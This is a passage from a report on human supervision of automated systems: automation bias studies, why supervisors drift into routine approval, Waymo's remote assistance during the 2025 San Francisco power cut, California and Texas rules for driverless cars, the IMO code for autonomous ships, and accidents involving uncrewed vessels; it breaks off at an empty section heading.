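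Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

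This is encouraging for armed forces that train their officers to use AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets had also scored higher when practising (77 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the public) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. A trial that assigned some cadets to training and others to none would be better evidence.

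The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Only about half of all trials offered correct advice, so these figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is implausible unless the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a trained supervisor refuses a sound proposal, a rate that matters a great deal when most proposals are sound.

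### Why approval becomes routine

Suppose a machine sends a supervisor 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. The supervisor refuses 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Wrong proposals (10) | Sound proposals (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 7 | about 50 |
| Approved | 3 | about 940 |

The supervisor approves three wrong proposals. Only 7 of the roughly 57 refusals, about one in eight, are justified, so the supervisor learns that a proposal that looks wrong is probably fine. Each mistaken refusal also delays the work and may bring a complaint, whereas the harm from a mistaken approval may appear much later or never be noticed.

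A supervisor who approved everything would be right 990 times, and the careful one only about 947 times, so an employer who scored staff on how often they decided correctly would rank the careful supervisor lower. Leaving aside the supervisor's time, careful checking is still worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about seven times as much harm as refusing a sound one (49.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.1), as a wrong action that might kill someone almost certainly does.

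If engineers improve the machine until only 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the work becomes even less rewarding. With the same habits, the supervisor would still refuse about 50 sound proposals but would be justified in only about one refusal in 72. The general formula for the share of refusals that are justified is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong ones that the supervisor refuses, and *f* is the share of sound ones that the supervisor refuses. For half the refusals to be justified in the original example, *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

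Reviewing 1,000 proposals at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If ten are wrong, one arrives every 50 minutes on average, which is longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could stay vigilant. If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco, the fastest way for staff to clear the queue is to approve requests without looking at them.

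### Green's case against relying on oversight

Requiring a human supervisor, even one who catches seven errors in ten, can do harm by making a faulty system look safe. Green makes this argument about government algorithms. Suppose an agency wants to use a system that critics call inaccurate or unfair. The law allows it on condition that a person makes the final decision, which answers the critics without improving the system. If that person then misses most of the errors, the public has accepted a system it might have rejected on its merits.

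In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because they remained free to disregard it. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can tell when the estimate is wrong.

In the example of 1,000 proposals, the supervisor reduces the number of harmful actions from 10 to 3 if the machine would have gone into service anyway. But if a regulator licenses the machine only because it has a supervisor, the rule increases the number from 0 to 3. Experiments that measure how many errors a supervisor catches cannot show whether the regulator would have licensed the machine without one, so that part of Green's argument needs evidence from licensing decisions. A regulator might also be right to accept the 3 harmful actions if the machine prevents more harm than it causes.

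Green's warning about misplaced blame applies to the school bus incident in Austin. The remote worker gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had designed the process so that one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, provide evidence that human oversight works, and submit both claims to public review.

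### What improves supervision

For drivers, Zhang and colleagues put numbers on several possible improvements by comparing conditions within the same experiments.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| The driver is not holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds shorter |
| The driver's second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
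| An alert instead of no alert | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| The driver can anticipate the alert | 0.54 seconds shorter |
| An alert that indicates where the hazard is | Almost none |

These effects are large compared with an average of 2.72 seconds, though the figures for sound, vibration and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. The effects do not simply add up, because a driver who already expects an alert has less to gain from a louder one. They are also effects on speed alone, and an alert that shows where the hazard is could help a driver choose the right manoeuvre without making the first movement any faster.

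Drivers respond better when they have more time, up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that gave drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard. Four seconds was the shortest time that kept collisions below the limit the researchers had set. Very early alerts have little further benefit, and drivers may dismiss them as false alarms. A fixed amount of time also suits some drivers and roads better than others, so Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. That would require sensors that detect hazards far enough ahead, and predictions that are reliable for the slowest drivers as well as the average one.

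Practice is the best-supported form of training, but the one-second gain came from repeating a takeover in the same experiment, so it may not last for months or carry over to a different emergency. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

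Selecting staff for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, might also help. *Highly automated driving* found that it was the main personal ability that predicted whether drivers avoided a collision when they took over. This is a reason to test the working memory of applicants for remote driving jobs, though the study does not establish how much safer a workforce selected this way would be.

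The case for fewer alarms rests more on reasoning than on measured gains. Bainbridge wrote that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse an operator. In the example of 1,000 proposals, suppose software sends the supervisor only the 100 most doubtful, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. If the supervisor's habits stay the same, they refuse 5.6 wrong proposals and 4.6 sound ones on average, so more than half the refusals are now justified. But 4.4 wrong proposals get through instead of 3, because the supervisor never sees two of them. The filter reduces harm only if the lighter workload raises the supervisor's detection rate from 70 per cent to more than 87.5 per cent (7 ÷ 8).

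Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend better training, design and procedures. They rely on case studies of Tesla cars, airliners and US air defence, whose Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Case studies can show what went wrong, but they don't measure how many errors the recommended changes would prevent.

Some failures develop within a few seconds, which is too fast for any of these remedies. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could deal with them, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

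### From volunteers to trained crews

Trained crews could do better or worse than the volunteers in these experiments. Crews know their equipment and are responsible for the consequences, whereas a driver in a simulator knows that nobody will get hurt. The setting can also reverse a result. In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, according to Georgia Tech, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In the smoke-filled building, people followed one.

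Crews also work with machines that fail far less often than those in experiments. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, because researchers need enough errors to count. A real system with that record would soon lose its users' trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The aircraft test, with sessions of only a few minutes, may therefore understate how often a supervisor would accept a rare mistake from a machine that had been right for months.

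An employer can test its staff under working conditions by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong into the real ones, while blocking the machine from acting on them. If a crew caught 70 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate would probably lie between about 60 and 79 per cent. At one planted error per 100 proposals, the test would take 10,000 proposals. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but would make staff more alert than usual. They might also stop trusting the machine, which was Bainbridge's objection to making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert.

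## Driverless cars in service: remote staff and emergency crews

Robotaxi companies employ people to supervise their cars remotely. The car drives itself and, when unsure, sends a query to a remote operations centre. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains how the state's new rules divide the work. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, sets it a new goal, or tells it to fall back to a safe state. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time.

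Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that companies differ in how far their remote staff monitor and control the cars. This affects how much time staff have to respond. An assistant usually answers a question from a car that can wait, whereas someone steering a moving car remotely is slowed by both the reaction times measured in takeover studies and the delay of the link.

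California requires both kinds of staff to be able to immobilise the car and to hold a driving licence, which may be foreign. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. The state sets no such limit for remote drivers of cars, although taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that a car that has asked waits for the answer. Because the cars waited, a human was in the loop at those junctions, whatever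 Waymo calls the arrangement.

The arrangement worked for the first few hours, and over the day the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals. At about 17:00 the number of requests rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and tried to get the cars parked or back to their depots. Its staff later told city supervisors that it had not done so earlier because its protocol was to let riders finish their trips. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

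Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to fetch it in the other cases. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary congestion.

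The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. It describes three cases in which Waymo cars obstructed the fire department:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 14:20 and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
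- An ambulance sent out at 17:14 met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 17:28 and again at 17:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue at 17:32. The city sent the robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at once and another five minutes later, but a Waymo car blocked the avenue and held up one of the crews. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 17:43 was still on hold at 17:53.

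The car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests began to pile up, so the backlog does not explain it, though it may explain the other two. The hotline also had its own queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had had to do during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline produced no effective response.

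SFMTA counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came in between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service. After rides are cancelled, the cars still have to get through the dark junctions to park or return to their depots.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account of slow answers fits this view.

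The cars' design still matters because it determined what they did while they waited. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve the industry's "level 4" label. That label is for cars that can reach a safe state without a person's help. A car stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance and endanger the patient waiting for it, even if the car's own passenger is safe.

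### How a queue grows

An example with invented numbers shows how fast a backlog can form. If each of 1,000 cars sends one request every 100 minutes, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 20 staff can handle 60 requests a minute, so on a normal day they are busy only a sixth of the time. If a blackout multiplies the requests by ten, to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait almost seven minutes (400 ÷ 60).

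This slightly overstates how fast the backlog grows, because a waiting car makes no new requests. With that correction, about 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the backlog levels off at 400, leaving two-fifths of the fleet stopped. The 600 cars still moving then make 60 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can answer, so the queue will not shrink until the blackout eases. The backlog could grow further if stopped cars trap others, which then request help too. Smith noticed Waymo cars blocking one another in pictures from San Francisco, and he suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first.

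The company could prevent this backlog by having 34 staff on duty instead of 20, but on a normal day about 30 of them would have nothing to do. It could also redesign the cars so that the surge stays below 60 requests a minute. If it sorted requests by urgency, a car in front of an ambulance could get its answer in seconds instead of minutes, though the queue would not be any shorter. Smith has seen weak systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thinks they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

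### Waymo's changes

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and with that added context the cars there ask for confirmation less often. Waymo wrote that the update would let the cars cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively". An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The company had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its fleet was small.

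At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. Its representatives would not say how many remote staff it has for each car on the road, or when it would have more capacity, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

So Waymo responded to an overloaded human check by using it less. Waymo said in its filing that the change reduces requests in a blackout, but gave no counts from before and after. It also didn't report how often remote assistants had stopped cars from making mistakes at dark signals. If they almost never did, the check mostly added delay, but without that figure we can't judge whether anything was lost by using it less.

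### What emergency crews may order or do by hand

When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and speaker. If the company's remote staff cannot move the car, they can release control to the firefighters, who drive it away. Each step takes people away from the emergency. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" service.

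A California law has given crews firmer powers since 1 July 2026. Under the text published by FindLaw:

- The company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of the cars on the road and be able to immobilise a car, move it as the crew directs, or let the crew move it.
- Each car must have a voice link through which a crew standing beside it can reach such a person, also within 30 seconds.
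- Emergency officials can order the cars out of an area. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.
- If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, and the law sets no deadline for clearing the street. A car may receive the order promptly and still be unable to leave because it is stuck behind other traffic or waiting for a confirmation. The law exempts lorries from the duties on voice links and overrides, and it gives access to an override only where there is one. In 2026 lawmakers considered a stricter bill, SB 1246. As the California State Assembly described it, every driverless commercial car would need a manual override, and companies would have to clear certain obstructions within 5 minutes if the car could drive and within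 30 if someone had to fetch it.

California police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. There is no set penalty. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own offence.

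Texas leaves more to the companies. Since 28 May 2026 a commercial operator has needed a state authorisation, which does not expire. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the operator must also file a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with its cars. The analysis mentions no time limit for answering a call and no power to order a fleet out of an area, so a crew's options depend largely on each company's plan. Police can issue traffic citations, which go to the owner or the authorised company.

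The state's own power over an authorised company is narrow. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the Texas motor vehicle department may act only if a car is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. Even then, it must normally give the company notice and reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation is restored automatically.

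An incident in Austin would test that threshold. After a gunman killed three people outside a bar there, a bystander filmed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance and other emergency vehicles, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Delaying an ambulance can create a substantial risk of death, which the Texas definition of serious bodily injury includes, even though a stationary car injures nobody directly.

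### California's freeway ban

In November 2026 California used a new power against Waymo. Since that April, the DMV has been able to impose limited restrictions on a company, for example on the number of cars, the hours or the type of road. Before then it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent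 hazard to public safety".

The DMV said it imposed the ban because of repeated incursions into construction zones, a problem Waymo had already tried to fix. The company had paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed service later in the year. After the ban, it suspended freeway rides in other states but continued testing there with trained specialists in the cars. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely.

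Remote confirmation is a poor remedy for this kind of error. A car asks for help when it is unsure, and it may not be unsure when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. If it does ask, it either keeps moving at freeway speed or stops in fast traffic while it waits. The traffic break exposed a different weakness. The patrol officers were signalling traffic to slow down by the way they drove, which human drivers understand. An emergency line or voice link does not help if the car does not recognise the order. The officer who swerved in front of the car was, in effect, overriding it manually from outside.

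The ban is a form of human control that does not depend on anyone's reaction time. The DMV withdrew pre-authorisation for one type of road six days after the Highway 101 incident, and left the city service running. This was too late to affect the cars in the closure, but it protects road workers from future incidents of this kind.

### The case for fewer human checks

People who want to leave more to the car can point to its crash record. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. On those figures, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If a strict rule on human approval forced the company to halve its service, and the passengers went back to human drivers, there would be 59 injury crashes over the same distance (9 + 50). A safeguard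 that keeps safer cars off the road is therefore justified only if it prevents a lot of harm.

Both percentages come from the company. Outsiders can check part of the calculation because federal rules require companies to report their crashes. By June 2026, the industry had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since 2021. The human crash rate is harder to check because it is an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same kinds of road. That estimate would have to be very wrong to eliminate an 82 per cent difference.

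A bigger problem with using the figure against remote staff is that Waymo's cars achieved it with the staff's help. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies the industry, suggests that remote assistance may be more critical to safety than anyone outside the companies knows. The comparison supports replacing human drivers with Waymo's whole system, including the people in Michigan and the Philippines, but it can't show how the cars would do alone. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

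### What companies publish and what they keep back

Most of what is known about the power cut became public because officials pressed for it. On 9 January 2026 Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that its stoppage figures were confidential. It released the total three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such figures in future. San Francisco still did not know where the cars had stopped or for how long, and wanted those details to plan for an earthquake. The city's own records are also incomplete, because staff handling the emergency often had no time to record that a robotaxi was in the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city found at least four such incidents.

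An earlier case gives regulators reason to want the raw data. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in the city. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

California's new reporting rules will fill only some of these gaps. Companies must now report each "immobilisation", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But the definition covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. It excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for a confirmation and then drives on. In more than 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops during the power cut, the car eventually moved off by itself, so the DMV would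 receive reports of at most about 64.

The incident records show that remote confirmation can fail because staff give the wrong answer, as happened in Austin, or because they answer too late, as happened many times in San Francisco. Working out how often either happens would require the total number of requests, the share that staff answered wrongly and the time the cars spent waiting. Waymo could probably supply much of this from its own logs, since investigators were able to reconstruct the exchange in Austin.

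## Ships without crews: the captain ashore and the right to override

Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers to its cars, but a ship has a commander, the master, and maritime rules have long assumed that the master is on board. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first worldwide safety code for ships whose master may be elsewhere, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Its provisions use the word "should", and their force depends on flag states, the countries that register ships and oversee their safety certificates.

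The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It applies only where a flag state finds existing rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. The technology must replace or augment work that people on board would otherwise do, so better automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. A single such function can be enough, even on a ship that still has a crew. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt. IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

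### The master's powers

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is always responsible for its safe operation, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. An incoming master should have enough time to grasp the situation and get to know the ship and the centre before taking over. Only one place can control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore should show which one.

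The master has to authorise the route, and the navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan, original or modified, until the master has approved it. Once the ship is under way, the master and the remote operators can be on the loop, supervising the system as it steers and avoids other ships. Both should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it.

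The navigation override should be simple to operate, available immediately and, like a factory emergency stop, independent of the system it overrides. But a master ashore can use it only through the command link, so the override is unavailable if that link fails, even if it is fully separate from the navigation system.

The code therefore also requires at least one "fallback state", a safe state that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its approved operating conditions. If an intruder takes over the remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should cut the centre off, and the ship should enter a fallback state unless another control location can take over.

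### A failing link and an approaching ferry

Suppose an uncrewed container ship is crossing a strait at night at 6 metres a second (about 12 knots), with its master in a centre ashore. A ferry is approaching from the right at 10.4 metres a second, at right angles to the ship's path. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide at 02:15. The international collision regulations normally require a powered ship to keep out of the way of another crossing from its right, so the container ship has to act.

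| Time | What happens | Who or what decides | Provision of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | The master approves a route with a margin of 500 metres on either side | The master | Voyage planning (16.4.1) and route limits (16.4.4) |
| 02:00 | The ship detects the ferry 10.8 kilometres away. It needs to turn 30 degrees to the right, which would take it outside the margin, so it alerts the master | The navigation system | Collision avoidance (16.4.3) and alerts about deviations (16.4.4) |
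| 02:03 | Heavy rain weakens the satellite link. The ship stops sending video but still sends radar data | The communications software, using priorities set in advance | Connectivity (17.2.7) |
| 02:07 | The master orders the turn, but the link fails before the order arrives | The master, without effect | Power to intervene (8.7.3) and override (16.5) |
| 02:09 | After two minutes without contact, the ship enters a fallback state in which it keeps clear of traffic and heads for a waiting area. It turns right | The navigation system, following a response that the designers chose and the flag state approved | Loss of connection (17.2.9) and fallback (8.4) |
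| 02:14 | The ship passes behind the ferry, about 660 metres away at the closest point | The navigation system | Collision avoidance (16.4.3) |
| 02:20 | The link returns. The master checks the situation and resumes the voyage | The master | Recovery from fallback (8.4.2) and time to grasp the situation (8.7.4) |

The master had seven minutes before the link failed, far longer than most drivers had in the takeover experiments. Even so, the ship got out of the ferry's way because its designers and the flag state's officials had in effect authorised the turn before the voyage.

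Under the code, the navigation system should alert the master when it has to deviate from the plan, and it should not modify the plan without approval. The code does not specify whether a short detour around a ferry counts as a modification, so the designers would have had to settle that themselves. If the ship had to stay within its 500-metre margin, it would have to straighten its course after 167 seconds and would pass only about 370 metres from the ferry. The fallback response should therefore include permission to leave the margin, much as a delivery drone needs separate permission to fly home.

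Stopping would also have worked here. If the ship slowed at 0.05 metres per second squared, it would stop within 360 metres, and the ferry would pass about 1.8 kilometres ahead. But the ship would then drift, and in a busy channel another vessel close behind might run into it. The right fallback state depends on the surroundings, and the code calls for more than one if the risk assessment shows a need.

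Investigators should be able to reconstruct all of this afterwards. The code calls for companies to keep records of remote operations and automated decisions for at least 30 days. This is long enough after a collision, when investigators can ask for the records at once. But if nobody reports a near miss within a month, the evidence may be gone.

### Responsible without the means to act

For 13 minutes the master in the example was responsible for a ship that could not receive orders. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, by the law-of-the-sea scholar da Luz, calls the general problem a "capability gap", where someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. The gap could also put the flag state in breach of its duties. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the state to "effectively exercise its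 jurisdiction and control" over its ships, which it does not do by naming a master who can only watch.

The code addresses each part of the gap. Operators should receive "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. The software should be explainable to the people who rely on it, and the company's safety rules should preserve the master's overriding authority. Da Luz reads these provisions as giving flag states a common framework for judging whether command from ashore is real.

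The weakness of these provisions is that they contain almost no figures. The code sets no maximum delay for the link and no minimum time for a handover, though Bainbridge's plant operators spent at least as long preparing for a shift as the whole encounter in the strait lasted. Each flag state must set these figures case by case. It can also agree to waive whole chapters, including those containing the override and connectivity provisions, depending on how the ship will operate. One provision, that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task, is unattainable as written because nobody ashore can take over while the link is down.

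Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that a function cannot be fully autonomous if a human must oversee it. This seems mostly a matter of words, since a system can run without help under set conditions while a person keeps the power to step in. Safety depends on whether the person can use that power in practice.

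Employers can also take away the master's right to override. *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, a report from the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, describes a vessel whose marine team was worried about worsening weather. Commercial pressure led to a longer mission that took the vessel beyond its planned limits, and it capsized in busy waters on the way home. The team had the right information and enough time, but the organisation did not act on the team's judgement. The master's overriding authority is meant to prevent this, but it works only if masters can refuse an order without losing their jobs.

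The code does not settle who pays if something goes wrong. In *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson expects that claims could reach remote operations centres and software developers as well as shipowners. That would at least make it harder to put all the blame on a master who could not have acted.

### One centre, several ships

A remote operations centre may supervise several ships at once. Suppose one operator watches five ships, and each needs undivided attention 5 per cent of the time, for example during one 15-minute encounter every five hours. When one ship needs the operator, there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the other four does too (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). This assumes that the ships need help independently of one another. If the same storm weakens all five ships' communication links, they may all need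 help together, as Waymo's cars did when the traffic lights went dark.

Under the code, the centre needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a plan, approved by every flag state involved, for sharing the watch among them. Screens that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship, and an operator should be able to pass a ship's alerts to another workstation. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. If the company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the flag state may need to review the original assumptions.

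These precautions are sensible, but passing on an alert helps only if a colleague is free. The code does not limit the number of ships per operator or expressly bar one person from being master of several ships, although it calls for "dedicated" operators, including the master, to be able to take control of a ship in an emergency. A flag state could test a proposed staffing level by simulating emergencies on two ships at once.

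### Rescuing people at sea

The law of the sea also requires flag states to make masters help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without seriously endangering their own ship or anyone on board. An uncrewed ship can change course towards a sinking boat, but it has nobody to throw a line or lift an unconscious swimmer.

The code calls for each ship to have a plan, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place for survivors to stay, with a way to talk to the centre ashore. According to Hill Dickinson, the International Maritime Rescue Federation thinks this leaves open how such a ship would retrieve people safely and where it would house them. The code also says the master should be on board whenever other "persons" are, which, read literally, would include anyone the ship had just rescued. The drafters presumably did not mean this, since they expected survivors to talk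 to the centre, but a mandatory code would need an explicit exception.

SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas* describes how a US Navy boat with nobody on board picked up US troops after an Iranian drone brought down their Army helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz on 8 June 2026. A crewless vessel can therefore rescue people in at least some conditions. A rescue would be harder if the vessel were a cargo ship, whose deck may be many metres above the water, or if the survivors were injured or untrained.

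### What has happened at sea so far

Little public evidence exists about overrides on civil ships. Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, published by the ship certification company DNV, notes that the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* has operated under human supervision since 2022. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the *Zhi Fei* as the first ship to complete an entire container voyage autonomously. These voyages show that the technology can do routine work. Neither account reports how often a person had to intervene, so the two accounts do not show how well people supervise such ships.

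In the best-documented accident, on 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie ran into an uncrewed research vessel belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The research vessel was less than 16 feet long and showed only about a foot of hull above the water. It was in a mode that returned it to set points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away, and it could not assess or avoid traffic. The collision caused one minor injury. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and concluded that the research vessel had in effect no proper lookout, as Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*.

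A remote pilot was on the loop throughout but, according to the NTSB report quoted in Swanson's (2026) *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, only "passively monitored" the vessel. Closer attention might have helped, though the pilot had few ways to warn anyone. The vessel had no horn or other audible signal, and the man driving the pleasure boat was not listening to his radio. His radar mast was folded down, and he never saw the vessel he hit.

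The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself and to where it operates. By this standard, a less capable vessel needs more active supervision, whereas one that mostly holds its position gives its supervisor very little to do. The IMO code calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive but doesn't explain how to design them. The US Coast Guard had been drafting its own guidance on uncrewed vessels since 2020 and, Swanson notes, had still not published it when the NTSB's report came out in October 2026.

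During a US Navy test off California on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a navy spokesperson who, citing a preliminary investigation, blamed an "inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

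In the second accident, in July, one drone boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix the software, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans reported the collision for Reuters that August and obtained videos of it. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from both software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside software that controlled them. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software, according to two other people. The navy and the boats' makers declined to comment, and no official findings on the causes appear to have followed the navy's preliminary statement.

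The explanation for both accidents therefore rests largely on one anonymous source. In the towing accident, a physical lock on the engine would have stopped the command from taking effect, whoever or whatever sent it. The July collision shows that a stationary boat is safe only if other vessels avoid it. The IMO code would not have covered these boats or the NOAA vessel, because they were far too small and were working for the government. Without knowing how many hours such vessels have run, we can't calculate an accident rate from these cases.

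### What the trial phase could measure

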